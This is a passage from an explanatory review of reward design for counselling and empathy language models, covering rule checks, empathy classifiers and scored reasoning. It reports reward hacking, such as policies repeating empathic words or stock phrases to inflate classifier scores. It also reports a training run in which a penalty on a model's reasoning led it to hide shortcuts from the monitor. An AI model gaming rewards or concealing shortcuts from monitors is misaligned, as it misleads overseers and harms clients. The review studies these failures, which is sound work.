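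Galland and colleagues did observe another shortcut. When they removed the two-level structure that plans the phases, the trained policy did nothing but give solutions, although clients in motivational interviewing are supposed to find their own. This policy still averaged 290 points with simulated clients, against 235 for an untrained language model with a good prompt. That advantage is uncertain because the scores varied widely (standard deviations of 169 and 106) and came from a single training run, but the policy clearly collapsed into one move. The full system used a variety of moves and averaged 394.

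They then compared the full system with the prompted model in a study of 56 people, most of whom talked about exercise. The 27 who spoke to the full system reported more rapport than the 29 who spoke to the prompted model (3.42 against 2.95 out of 5). But despite the full system's large gain in points, the two groups didn't differ significantly in how they rated the quality of the motivational interviewing or in their motivation to change, which was the purpose of the conversation.

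The questionnaire results suggest that the reward may have a drawback. Asked whether the counsellor pushed them forward when they became unwilling to talk about an issue, participants gave the full system 2.63 on a scale from 1 to 4, and the prompted model 2.03. One would expect this from a policy that earns 50 or 100 points per disclosure. But this is one of sixteen items, and scores also rose on several favourable ones, including help in recognising the need to change. The results therefore give some support to the inference that the reward steers clients into disclosures, but do not establish it. Galland and colleagues acknowledge that their hand-written reward is open to hacking.

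### When every reply passes

In GRPO, a component affects training only while the replies in a group differ on it. Suppose Yao and colleagues' model writes four replies that all pass the format check, and two of them also pass the answer check. The rewards are 2, 2, 1 and 1, the mean is 1.5, and the advantages before scaling are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Without the format point, the rewards would be 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages would be the same. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) proves this in general. Adding a constant C to every reward also adds C to the mean, so C cancels when the mean is subtracted, and the standard deviation doesn't change.

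The component has then saturated, and the others steer training. Its nominal weight no longer says anything about its influence. Where the method divides by the standard deviation, saturation also magnifies the differences that remain. Take four replies with the same emotion score under Yuan and colleagues' reward, to which the judge gives 0.74, 0.72, 0.72 and 0.70:

| Judge's score | Advantage if the first reply fails the format check | Advantage if all four pass |
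|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | −1.73 | +1.41 |
| 0.72 | +0.59 | 0 |
| 0.72 | +0.59 | 0 |
| 0.70 | +0.55 | −1.41 |

While one of the four replies fails the format check, that check dominates the training signal, and training makes the reply the judge rated highest less likely. Once all four pass, the gap in advantage between the replies scoring 0.72 and 0.70 is about thirty times as large. A policy that has learned the format by imitation may reach this state almost at once, and training then mostly reinforces the judge's preferences, including any quirks.

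A saturated rule still affects training, but only when a reply breaks it. If a later reply drops a tag, the scores in its group differ again and that reply gets a negative advantage.

In Yao and colleagues' setup, the whole reward saturates when all four replies in a group pass both checks. Each reply then scores 2, so one just above the threshold earns as much as an excellent one. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) found that adding deliberately constructed wrong answers was the most effective way to recover a learning signal from such groups. That is harder in counselling, where it is less clear what counts as wrong. But saturation also limits gaming, because a policy earns nothing extra for exceeding the threshold. For example, Cho and colleagues' length reward stopped rising at 15 tokens, so it did not encourage longer replies beyond that point.

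### Where rules work well

A format check takes almost no computation, while Yao and colleagues set aside a whole graphics processor for their learned reward model. The check always gives the same output the same score, and a developer can see exactly why a reply lost points. A warmer tone or a confident claim of empathy doesn't make up for a missing tag. Rule checks therefore suit requirements that a developer can write down completely, such as the layout of an output.

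Rule checks weaken when a rule depends on labels from another model. The points in *DREAM* are easy to understand, but a language model decides which utterances earn them. That model had a macro F1 score of 0.7 out of 1, a measure that accounts for both missed and false labels and is averaged over all categories. A policy trained on those points can gain reward from the classifier's mistakes as well as from the rule.

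## What does an empathy classifier reward?

An empathy classifier replaces a hand-written rule with one learned from people's ratings of supportive messages. What it rewards therefore depends on which messages the raters saw, what they counted as empathy, and which features of the text best predict their ratings.

### From ratings to a reward

Much of this work builds on EPITOME, a scheme from *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020). Sharma, Miner and colleagues designed it for online forums where untrained volunteers answer people in distress. It divides empathy into three mechanisms, and raters mark each one as absent (0), weak (1) or strong (2), so a reply can earn up to 6 points. The examples below answer someone who writes that they are about to have an anxiety attack.

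| Mechanism | What the supporter does | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | Expresses warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretation | Conveys an understanding of the person's feelings or experience | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Exploration | Asks about feelings or experiences the person hasn't stated | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

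A reply that only gives advice or facts scores 0 on all three.

Eight crowdworkers labelled 10,143 pairs of posts and replies from Reddit and the peer support platform TalkLife. Each first received up to an hour of phone training and feedback on 50 to 100 practice posts. Their agreement averaged 0.69 on Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), higher than the roughly 0.60 in earlier studies of face-to-face therapy.

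The classifier uses one language model to encode the post, another to encode the reply, and a layer to relate the two. On the Reddit data, it gave the right label 79 per cent of the time for emotional reactions, 84 for interpretations and 93 for explorations. Those figures are less impressive given that always answering "absent" would be right about 66, 53 and 84 per cent of the time.

A developer can turn the classifier's output into a reward in several ways. For each label *k* the classifier computes a raw score, or logit, z_k, and a formula called softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

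p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_0) + e^(z_1) + e^(z_2))

The reward can be the predicted level, the probability of the highest level, or that level's logit. Suppose the logits for absent, weak and strong are 0, 1 and 3, so that "strong" has a probability of 84 per cent. If the policy changes its wording and the logit for "strong" rises to 6, the probability becomes 99 per cent. A further rise to 9 adds less than 1 percentage point to the probability but another 3 points to a logit reward, so a policy trained on the logit still gains by making a reply sound more empathic when it already counts as highly empathic.

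### PARTNER and the first gains

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support*, used the EPITOME classifier to train PARTNER, a system that edits a volunteer's reply by inserting or replacing sentences. Its reward has four terms:

r = 1.0·r_e + 10·r_f + 0.1·r_c + 0.1·r_m

Here r_e is the rise in the EPITOME score from the original reply to the edited one, and r_f is fluency, measured by how predictable the text is to another language model. r_c measures coherence, meaning how well a new sentence fits those around it. r_m is higher when the post and the reply help to predict each other, which should penalise a reply that could follow any post.

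Imitation training alone produced edits that raised the EPITOME score by 0.75 on average, and adding reinforcement learning increased the gain to 1.64. The average volunteer reply on TalkLife scores only 1.09 in total. But the same classifier both supplied the reward and measured the gain, so the gain shows only that the optimisation worked.

MIME, a rival empathic chatbot that imitates the other person's emotions, achieved the second-largest rise in empathy score (1.21) even though it gave much the same reply to most posts. Only 2 per cent of its word pairs were distinct, compared with 38 per cent for PARTNER. It replied "That is a good thing to do" to someone who feared they had lost their only two friends.

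As a held-out measure, Sharma and colleagues asked six graduate students in clinical psychology to compare replies. The students preferred PARTNER to all four rival systems for both empathy and specificity, so here the classifier score and independent judgement improved together. But they preferred rewrites by people with clinical training to PARTNER's 80 to 90 per cent of the time. When PARTNER won, it had typically added something empathic to a reply that the human expert had left unchanged.

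### The policy that repeated empathic words

The clearest small case of gaming is in *A Multilingual Virtual Guide for Self-Attachment Technique* (Law, Hu and colleagues, 2022). Self-Attachment is a self-help therapy in which people imagine their adult self caring for their childhood self. To build a Mandarin chatbot that would guide users through the exercises, the team trained a small Chinese language model to rewrite the chatbot's stock lines more empathically.

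Their classifier was a version of XLM-R, a multilingual language model. It learned from 1,100 rewrites that people had rated from 0 to 2 for empathy, which the team had translated from English by machine and then corrected. It reached 90 per cent accuracy. The policy trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method from which GRPO derives, on this reward:

r = w_e·r_e + w_s·r_s + w_f·r_f

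The empathy term r_e is the logit for "highly empathic". The semantic term r_s comes from a second classifier that tries to recognise which stock line a rewrite conveys, and is the logit for the correct line. The fluency term is

r_f = 1/PPL − RP

where PPL is perplexity, which is low when a language model finds the text easy to predict, and RP is a penalty for every repeated word other than common function words.

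When Law and colleagues removed the repetition penalty, the policy repeated keywords and empathic terms to raise the empathy and semantic rewards. The rest of the fluency term evidently didn't prevent this, perhaps because repeated text is easy to predict and so can have low perplexity. They report the result in one sentence, without scores or sample outputs, so readers can't tell how far the gaming went.

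They included the semantic term as a precaution. They warn that without it the policy might write highly empathic text with the wrong content, but they don't report a run in which this happened. Suppose a stock line asks whether the last exercise made the user feel worse. A warm sentence about how brave the user has been could get a high empathy score but omit the question.

The classifier's 90 per cent accuracy gave little protection against gaming, because it was measured on rewrites by people who were trying to write good lines. Few of them would have repeated one comforting word over and over. The policy could find such text by trial and error, and PPO then made it more likely.

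The full reward produced usable lines, though results differed starkly between training runs and depended on the weights. The team checked every line before use and found no problematic content in those from the final model. In five-day trials, 85 per cent of participants who used this version agreed that the chatbot seemed highly empathic, compared with 86 per cent for a version trained by imitation and 88 per cent for an earlier English chatbot. More participants found the lines fluent with reinforcement learning than with imitation (96 against 77 per cent), but fewer felt engaged (85 against 93 per cent). The trials can't show what the empathy classifier added, because they had only 13 to 27 people each and the imitation version also used the classifier in training.

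### What human raters found in PAL and MATE

Human raters rated PAL more favourably. PAL is a counselling model for crime victims and for people trying to change habits such as smoking or drinking. Mishra, Priya and Ekbal (2023), in *PAL to Lend a Helping Hand*, trained it on a weighted sum of eight rewards. Six concern politeness and empathy, and the other two encourage variety and consistency with the conversation.

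Four of the six rewards use classifiers with three levels of politeness or empathy. Their target is the level in a reference reply, which may show only a little empathy, so adding warmth shouldn't always increase the reward. Three annotators, two with doctorates in linguistics and one with a master's degree, labelled some of the data from scratch and corrected a model's suggested labels for the rest.

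The published formula for these four rewards doesn't match that aim:

R = p(reference reply) − δ·p(generated reply), with δ of at least 1

Here *p* is the classifier's probability for the target level. If δ = 1 and the reference reply has *p* = 0.9, a generated reply with the same *p* gets a reward of 0, while one with *p* = 0.2 gets 0.7. The accompanying text instead describes a penalty for departing from the reference, and the trained model did match the target levels more often, so the code probably differs from the formula.

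Three evaluators with postgraduate degrees then talked with the systems and rated them from 1 to 5. For crime victims, PAL scored 3.98 for the appropriateness of its empathy, against 3.49 for a version with the reward set to zero. For habit change, it scored 2.81 against 2.42. Ratings of fluency, consistency and lack of repetition also rose, as did the classifiers' scores.

This is evidence that a reward containing empathy classifiers can improve how people rate replies. The evaluators didn't rate a version without the six politeness and empathy rewards, so the two other rewards may account for part of the gain. Mishra and colleagues also report that PAL sometimes asks too many questions. After three or four short answers such as "Yes" or "I don't know", they report, it begins to drift and may repeat itself.

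*Facilitating Early Maladaptive Schema–Guided Polite and Empathetic Psychotherapeutic Support* (Priya and Ekbal, AAAI 2026) presents a successor called MATE. Its classifiers detect strategies, such as validation and perspective taking, instead of levels of empathy. GPT-4o-mini assigned most of the labels, and people relabelled those that a checking model flagged as doubtful. Another language model, GPT-J, wrote the conversations in one of the two datasets, so the classifier for that dataset learned largely from one model's labels on another model's text. The published reward has the same puzzling subtraction as PAL's.

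On real counselling transcripts, human raters gave MATE 4.19 out of 5 for fitting its empathy strategy to the client's emotion, and gave the next-best system, a fine-tuned Phi-3, 3.51. MATE also has extra networks for choosing strategies, so we can't attribute its whole lead to the classifier reward. In both studies, the raters scored qualities that the reward included, and neither study measured whether clients got better.

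### Which kind of empathy can a classifier detect?

Expressed empathy is what the words convey to a reader, and perceived empathy is what the client feels they received. Accurate understanding means the counsellor is right about the client. Suppose the client who drinks on weeknights hears, "It must be so lonely in the evenings." The reply expresses empathy, and the client may find it kind, but it is wrong if they drink because three children have been shouting since five o'clock.

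EPITOME's labels cover expressed empathy. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that seekers may perceive something different, and explain that asking people in distress to rate replies is difficult and ethically risky. They did find indirect signs of perceived empathy in seekers' behaviour on TalkLife. Seekers gave 45 per cent more likes to strongly empathic replies than to replies without empathy, and were 79 per cent more likely to follow a volunteer after a reply that scored at least 1. But strong explorations received 44 per cent fewer likes and 47 per cent more replies, so adding the three scores combines things that seekers react to differently.

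To judge whether a reply shows accurate understanding, a classifier would at least have to compare it with what the client wrote. The EPITOME classifier receives the client's post but makes little use of it. When its developers removed the post, the classifier's accuracy fell by no more than 1.5 percentage points.

Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Empathy Identification Systems are not Accurately Accounting for Context* by inserting a stock phrase into one reply in each of 1,000 technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. With phrases such as "I know how you feel", the classifier detected an emotional reaction in 992 chats. With phrases such as "What happened?", it detected an exploration in 994. A mixture of phrases meant to trigger an interpretation worked in 444 chats, but "I feel the same way" worked in 989. Results were similar for everyday chats.

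Ubuntu chats are very different from the classifier's training data, so it probably makes fewer such mistakes on ordinary forum replies. However, reinforcement learning can move a policy towards unusual text that scores well, and a stock phrase is very easy for the policy to add.

A model could answer the client who dreads tomorrow's presentation with "This must be terrifying. I feel really sad for you. Are you feeling alone right now?" Under EPITOME's definitions, this reply would probably earn all 6 points, both here and after many other messages. A reply that reminds the client how the dread eased last month and asks what would make the opening slide manageable would probably earn fewer. If both appeared in the same GRPO group, training would favour the stock reply. This prediction is based on the definitions, and nobody has reported running the classifier on these two replies.

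The scheme also counts describing a similar experience, such as the supporter's own anxiety attacks, as a strong interpretation. A volunteer may have had the experience, but a counselling model would have to invent it to earn the points.

A model that scores high under one definition of empathy may not score high under another. *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing* (2022) found studies that never defined empathy, associated it with politeness, or used it interchangeably with sympathy. In *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025), Lahnala, Welch and colleagues trained models on one of 18 empathy tasks and then adapted them to another. Training on tasks that labelled specific components of empathy improved performance on other tasks more often, and harmed it less often, than training on broader tasks. Lahnala, Welch and colleagues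 class EPITOME as one of the broader tasks because its raters score each mechanism of empathy only as none, weak or strong.

A developer who wants to reward perceived empathy can instead train on users' own ratings. *From Measurement to Expertise* (Shayegani, Suh and colleagues, 2025) used 672 conversations between people and AI assistants in which the users had rated the empathy they experienced. These ratings correlated strongly with satisfaction (.64), but the same people gave both ratings, so a general liking for the assistant could have raised both.

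The users also wanted much more empathy when discussing distress than when learning a skill. A reward that always increases with empathy would therefore not match their preferences. Shayegani and colleagues trained models to suit each type of task and report that empathy scores rose by an average factor of 2.43. They measured this with their own metrics and reward models, so it doesn't show that users would notice the difference.

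A better check on a classifier would keep the reply fixed and change what came before it. *AEQ-Bench* (2026) does this for models that process speech by placing the same recorded sentence in different contexts. For text, Lee and colleagues suggest cases such as answering news of a promotion with "That's terrible, I'm sorry." If a classifier scores that reply the same as it would after news of a death, it is rewarding the phrase alone.

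### The case for using classifiers anyway

Developers who use empathy classifiers can argue that clinicians are too scarce to score replies at the scale training requires. PARTNER's training ran for 20,000 steps of 16 examples each, which required about 320,000 scores. Sharma and colleagues consider expert rewriting the best way to make replies more empathic, but not feasible for millions of conversations.

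Developers can also inspect a classifier. The EPITOME model marks the words that support each label, so they can see whether a high score came from "I know how you feel" or from something specific to the client. Because the model is fixed, anyone with access can insert a phrase into a thousand replies and count the scoring errors. But such an audit protects a policy only if it happens before training, and PARTNER had already been trained with the classifier as its reward by the time of the Ubuntu test in 2023.

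The remaining defence, that the classifier is only one reward term among several, holds only up to a point. In the Self-Attachment experiments, the repetition penalty stopped the observed gaming, but having other terms wasn't enough by itself. Without the penalty, the policy began to repeat itself even though the reward still included the semantic term and the rest of the fluency term, and the semantic term added to the incentive to repeat.

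Removing PARTNER's reward term against generic replies made little difference to the automatic scores. The average rise in empathy fell from 1.64 to 1.61, specificity barely changed, and the share of distinct word pairs rose slightly. But the clinical psychology students preferred the empathy of the full version about 55 per cent of the time.

A reward term with a small weight can still account for most of the gain in reward. PARTNER gave fluency ten times the weight of empathy, but most of the measured gain between the imitation stage and the final model came from the empathy classifier, whose term rose by 0.89. The weighted fluency term fell by about 0.03, though it may have kept out ungrammatical text.

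A developer could reduce the pressure with a threshold like the one in Yao and colleagues' answer reward, although a response might still pass it with a single stock phrase.

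## How is a model's reasoning scored, and what does the score miss?

Some developers train the model to write an analysis of the client before it replies, then score that analysis so that the reward depends on more than the reply's wording. If a client who drinks on weeknights gets a reply about loneliness, the analysis may show whether anything in the conversation supported that reply.

*PEER* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds that most emotional support datasets record only what the supporter said. A model trained to imitate these replies is never shown why they were appropriate, and even strong models often fall back on generic sympathy or premature advice. Scoring only the reply does little to help, because a low score doesn't show whether the model misread the client or understood the client and responded badly.

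Existing designs differ in how much of the reasoning they score. Dai and colleagues score only the final answer, Wang and colleagues score each step, and *MOCC-R1* scores how well the steps and the reply fit together.

### Scoring the answer to an exam question

The psychology exam questions on which Dai and colleagues train Psyche-R1, a Chinese-language model, are multiple-choice, and some have several correct options. The accuracy reward compares the set of options the model chose, â, with the correct set, a:

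R_acc = 1 if â = a

R_acc = |â ∩ a| / |a| if â misses some correct options but includes no wrong ones

R_acc = −1 otherwise

If the correct options are A, C and D, choosing A and C scores 0.67, while choosing A, B and C scores −1. The rule favours caution. Suppose a model is certain of A and C and unsure only about D. Leaving D out scores 0.67 if D is correct and 1 if it isn't, while including it scores 1 if D is correct and −1 if it isn't. Including D gives a higher expected score only if the model is more than 86 per cent sure of it.

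The model must put its reasoning between the right tags, but the content of that reasoning doesn't affect the score. A correct answer gets the same score whether the reasoning before it is careful or irrelevant. Reinforcement learning therefore improves the reasoning only where better reasoning produces more correct answers. The earlier imitation stage shaped the reasoning more directly, because it trained the model on explanations that a language model had written and revised. Dai and colleagues kept only explanations that ended in the correct answer.

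For reinforcement learning they selected 19,000 questions that three other models had all answered wrongly, and added about 8,000 exam questions. They then tested the model on questions from China's national examination for psychological counsellors:

| Training | Case analysis | Professional ethics | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.0% | 73.4% | 63.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 36.7% | 77.7% | 73.3% |
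| Imitation only | 48.5% | 83.8% | 73.4% |
| Both | 67.1% | 86.1% | 79.1% |

The 67.1 per cent for case analysis doesn't fit the paper's main results, where the same model gets 63.3 per cent on case questions with one correct option and 56.3 per cent on those with several. An overall score can't be higher than both of the scores it combines. By the main results, reinforcement learning added between 8 and 15 percentage points on cases, still a substantial gain.

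It is much less clear whether it also improved counselling. On 200 samples from a counselling test set, GPT-4o rated Psyche-R1 above its base model on all four measures, including emotional empathy (2.33 against 1.52). But Psyche-R1's imitation stage had included 73,000 empathetic dialogues, which could account for the whole improvement, since the comparison had no version trained by imitation alone.

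Comparisons with other models suggest that exam results are a poor guide to how well a model counsels. EmoLLM, an earlier psychological model, averaged 47.5 per cent on the exam against Psyche-R1's 74.4. Yet GPT-4o rated EmoLLM slightly higher for conversation strategy (2.84 against 2.78) and clearly higher for state and attitude (2.34 against 2.11). A model could choose "avoidance maintains anxiety" as the right answer in an exam and still tell a client anxious about tomorrow's presentation to stay at home.

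### Scoring each step

Wang and colleagues reward the three-step analysis that their model, PEER, writes before it replies. First, it summarises the conversation and decides whether it is time to explore, reassure or suggest action. Next, it infers the client's emotional state, using a photograph of the client's face if there is one. Then it chooses one of eight support strategies.

GPT-4o wrote step-by-step analyses and replies for 5,467 dialogues to provide training data for a scorer. Twenty trained crowdworkers then marked each step true or false and compared GPT-4o's reply with the original. In one dialogue, a supporter recommends online games to a person who is alone for the holidays. The person thanks the supporter and leaves to try them. GPT-4o's analysis still describes the person as sad and needing further exploration and reassurance. The crowdworkers marked all three steps false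 because the person's mood had lifted and the conversation was over.

The resulting reward model, UnifiReward, judges the steps one after another and then judges the reply in the light of them. Written out, the reward is:

r = 0.5·(s_1 + s_2 + s_3) + 0.5·w + f

Each *s* is 1 if UnifiReward marks that step true, *w* is 1 if UnifiReward rates the reply at least as good as a reference reply, and *f* is 1 if the output contains every required part. Each is 0 otherwise.

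The analysis is worth 1.5 of the 3 available points, and the reply only 0.5. An output with three sound steps and a poor reply scores 2.5, while one with a good reply and two faulty steps scores 2. If both appear in the same GRPO group, training favours the output with the poor reply. Considering the steps when judging the reply may make *w* more accurate, but a poor reply still lowers the score by only half a point.

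UnifiReward also misses many faulty steps. On 563 test dialogues, it caught far more of them than GPT-4o did without special training, but fewer than a third of the wrong inferences about emotion:

| Step | Wrong steps caught by GPT-4o | Wrong steps caught by UnifiReward | Average reward for a wrong step, out of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | 6% | 67% | 0.16 |
| Emotional state | 4% | 30% | 0.35 |
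| Strategy | 11% | 43% | 0.29 |

The last column follows from the second-to-last. A wrong inference about the client's feelings passes 70 per cent of the time, so it earns 0.35 points on average. A correct one earns at most 0.5, so reading feelings accurately adds no more than 0.15 points on average. For replies, UnifiReward and the annotators chose the same verdict, out of four, 62 per cent of the time.

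Separate models for steps and replies did worse than UnifiReward. They caught 55, 20 and 21 per cent of the wrong steps and matched 51 per cent of the verdicts on replies. But most of UnifiReward's lead came from training on dialogues that GPT-4o had rewritten in various personal styles. Without those dialogues, it caught 55, 22 and 25 per cent of the wrong steps and matched 54 per cent of the verdicts on replies.

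During reinforcement learning the policy's replies became more repetitive, so Wang and colleagues divided the reward by two measures of similarity:

r' = r / ((1 + τ·s_group)(1 + τ·s_history))

Here s_group is a reply's average similarity to the other replies in its group, and s_history is its average similarity to what either person has already said. The factor τ is close to 0 for very short replies and close to 1 for longer ones. With τ at 1 and both similarities at 0.5, a perfect score of 3 falls to 1.33. In counselling, a reflection deliberately restates what the client has said, so this correction may lower its score for repetition.

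Language models rated the trained versions in simulated support conversations. The average score was 74.0 out of 100 after imitation, 86.6 after reinforcement learning with UnifiReward, and 88.9 with the correction for repetition. The original model scored 84.2 before any of this training, so much of the gain after imitation recovered what imitation had lost. In a separate evaluation, three human annotators compared 200 replies from PEER and three general-purpose models, and Wang and colleagues describe PEER's performance as "competitive".

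None of these comparisons shows whether scoring the reasoning helped, because the experiments include no version that was rewarded for its reply but not for its reasoning steps.

The reward has no separate term for suggesting where clients in crisis can get help, so it does little to reinforce this. In a safety test with 104 crisis messages, the original model suggested a professional, a hotline or a trusted person in 10 per cent of its replies. That rose to 40 per cent after imitation, then fell to 31 per cent in the final model. With so few messages, the fall may be due to chance.

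### Scoring the fit between analysis and reply

A model can write a sound analysis and then give a reply that doesn't follow it. *MOCC-R1* addresses this problem in a model trained on 203 hours of recorded sessions by 154 qualified counsellors. Before each reply, the model describes the client's state, names one of five broad therapeutic principles, such as facilitating insight, and plans a specific action.

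A frozen language model judges two links. Grounded plan coherence is whether the conversation supports the description of the client and whether the plan suits that description. Plan execution is whether the reply carries out the plan. Each link gets 1.0 for full, 0.6 for substantial, 0.3 for weak or 0 for none, and the lower score counts:

r_consistency = min(r_plan, r_execution)

Taking the minimum means that an excellent plan can't make up for a reply that ignores it. The final reward is

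r_final = r_outcome · [α + (1 − α)·r_consistency], with α = 0.5

where r_outcome measures the reply:

r_outcome = r_safety · (0.70·content + 0.15·empathy + 0.10·diversity + 0.05·format)

The content term measures how similar the model's reply is to what the human counsellor said next, and the empathy term measures how closely the reply's EPITOME scores match those of the counsellor's reply. The safety term is either 1 or 0.

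Suppose a reply has an outcome score of 0.8 and a fully coherent plan but follows that plan only weakly. Its consistency score is 0.3, which gives a multiplier of 0.65 and a reward of 0.52. A reply with an outcome score of 0.5 and full consistency gets 0.50, so the first reply still ranks higher. If the first reply had ignored its plan completely, it would have scored 0.40 and ranked lower. The consistency multiplier can halve the outcome score but never raise it, and an unsafe reply gets no reward however well it fits the plan.

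Consistency may have more influence than this suggests. If the outcome scores in a group are close, the multiplier determines which reply training favours. The outcome score also measures quality narrowly, since 70 per cent of it depends on how closely the reply resembles one counsellor's words.

The clearest test compares two models that went through the same imitation stage and then trained on the same data, one with the outcome reward alone and the other with the consistency multiplier. GPT-5.5, which was not used in training, judged an output inconsistent if either link was weak or absent. The table also includes a model that writes no analysis. The gaps measure distance from the human counsellor's EPITOME scores, so smaller is better.

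| Model | Inconsistent outputs | Word overlap with counsellor (ROUGE-L) | Interpretation gap | Exploration gap | Emotional reaction gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis, outcome reward only | 43.3% | 11.6 | 32.6 | 95.0 | 9.9 |
| Analysis, outcome and consistency | 11.8% | 14.2 | 27.6 | 87.4 | 13.2 |
| No analysis, outcome reward only | – | 13.9 | 30.2 | 90.9 | 11.5 |

The consistency reward worked as intended. The pass rate for execution rose from 60 to 89 per cent, and coherence rose from 85 to 96. But the gap between the model's expressions of warmth and concern and the counsellor's grew by about a third.

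The last row also gives context for the higher word overlap. With the outcome reward alone, the model that wrote an analysis had lower overlap than the model that wrote none. Adding the consistency reward gave it a very small lead. The comparison is only approximate because the model without an analysis had more examples to imitate, but it gives little support to the idea that writing an analysis greatly improves the reply.

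Human raters saw a larger difference. A clinical psychologist and two graduate students in clinical psychology compared the two analysis-writing models on 300 test cases and found the one trained for consistency more helpful in 67 per cent of comparisons and less helpful in 10 per cent. The reward does not include helpfulness, so here a reasoning score and independent clinical judgement rose together. But the raters also scored consistency, so they must have read the analyses, and a coherent plan may have made the reply that followed look better.

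### Good analysis and bad counselling

In 19.8 per cent of cases in the same experiments, the model trained on outcomes alone wrote a plan that the conversation supported and that could have led to a good reply, but then neither followed the plan nor wrote a reply of similar quality. Consistency training reduced the rate to 6.0 per cent.

When the model was trained on the outcome reward alone, 40.1 per cent of its outputs were good replies that the written plan didn't support, so it could evidently answer well without relying on its plan. Consistency training lowered that figure to 11.0 per cent. The replies may have come to depend on the plans, or the model may have learned to write plans that suit the replies it was likely to give anyway.

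The imitation stage could encourage the second habit. The recordings contain no notes on what the counsellors were thinking, so a language model reconstructed each plan after seeing the counsellor's actual reply. *MOCC-R1* acknowledges that the reward doesn't establish that the written analysis causes the reply. A developer could investigate by changing the plan mid-generation, for example from reflecting to asking a question, and checking whether the reply changes with it, but the paper reports no such test.

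A policy can also make its plan easier to carry out. In the paper's example, an interviewer asks a client about drinking, and the client says it has caused no social problems. The model trained for consistency plans to reflect this back, and does. The human counsellor instead asked whether the client had given up any important activities because of alcohol. The model's reply follows its plan but doesn't move the assessment forward. If simple plans like this earn full marks more reliably than ambitious ones, training will favour them, though nobody has measured whether it does.

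A model can also pass with a vague plan. In Wang and colleagues' showcase conversation, the seeker feels burdened by change. The plan in PEER's analysis is to continue reassuring the seeker and to offer practical suggestions, such as building a routine. Almost any supportive reply would fit that plan.

Finally, a consistent plan can be a bad one. For the client who dreads tomorrow's presentation, a model might write that the client is overwhelmed, plan to relieve the pressure, and suggest calling in sick. The conversation supports the description, and the reply carries out the plan. The judge is told to assess consistency, not whether it would have chosen the same intervention, so it could well give this output full marks even though the reply encourages avoidance.

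### What happens when a penalty reads the reasoning

None of the three counselling papers measured whether a policy had learned to write analysis that scored well while its replies stayed the same or got worse. Some evidence on the general problem comes from *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which describes a training run where Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking, or taking shortcuts, to a model's written reasoning.

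Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26 per cent more frequent, while words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning. Anyone who monitored only the wording would have concluded that the model was improving. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

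In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports the explanation that the penalty caused the change in wording. The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model, and it doesn't concern counselling.

The mechanism also applies to counselling rewards. Any score that depends on the wording of an analysis can reward the policy for changing that wording, which may be easier than improving the reply. Suppose a model can't identify what a client feels and will reply with a sympathetic stock phrase. If it writes that the emotion is unclear, the analysis would probably fail UnifiReward's emotion step. A confident guess that the client is anxious might pass, even though the client would get the same reply.

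The percentages do not apply to counselling models. Google's penalty discouraged mentioning a shortcut, whereas the counselling rewards encourage a full and plausible account. *MOCC-R1* also deducts reward when the reply departs from the plan, which discourages analysis unrelated to the reply. Counselling analyses follow a template learned by imitation, so even before reinforcement learning began they were more like case notes than private reasoning.

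The reward for exam answers in Psyche-R1 is closer to Google's comparison run, since it doesn't depend on what the reasoning contains and so puts no direct pressure on it. Indirect pressure is still possible. Even when no reward depends on the reasoning, training on user feedback can distort it, and habits rewarded in replies can spread into it.

### Is it worth scoring the reasoning?

The best argument for scoring a model's reasoning is that people can check a written analysis. A clinical supervisor who reads only the reply has to guess why the model gave advice. If the reason given in the analysis is that the client is ready for practical suggestions, the supervisor can look for evidence of that in the conversation and object if there is none.

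People may also find an analysis easier to judge than a reply. Wang and colleagues' annotators agreed more closely on whether a step was correct (Fleiss' kappa of 0.69) than on which reply was better (0.56). Both figures cover only the labels the team kept. For replies, the team had discarded cases where no two annotators agreed, so the real difference may be larger.

*CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that a monitor with access to a coding model's reasoning detected reward hacking much better than one with access to only its actions and outputs. But that advantage depends on the reasoning containing evidence of the hacking. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) addresses the concern that reasoning may be incomplete even when its wording isn't rewarded.

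If a developer uses the analysis only to train better replies, and clinicians who see only the replies prefer them, it matters little whether the analysis accurately describes how the model produced them. But it matters a great deal if a supervisor uses the analysis to decide which replies to trust.

Consistency training removes a useful warning for that supervisor. A mismatch between plan and reply used to mark an output as worth a closer look. After training, mismatches are much rarer, and more of the remaining bad replies will come with plans that fit them. The supervisor then has to judge the plan against the conversation, and can't take its agreement with the reply as a sign that the counselling is sound.

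## How reliable are expert preference rankings?

Rule checks, empathy classifiers and reasoning evaluations each rely on someone's view of good counselling. An expert preference model is meant to learn such a view from clinicians' choices.

A clinician who ranks four replies from best to worst provides six pairwise comparisons. Training fits the reward model's scores to these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula has no term for who made each choice or why, so the method works best if the experts share a standard.

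### Preferences that GPT-4o supplied

Zhang and colleagues first called their dataset PsychoCounsel-Preference, but they call it PsyCoPref in the version they published in July 2026. The dataset is based on seven principles for answering a client: empathy, relevance to the individual, clear and concise wording, avoidance of harm, encouragement of self-exploration, support for autonomy and confidence, and sensitivity to how ready the client is to change.

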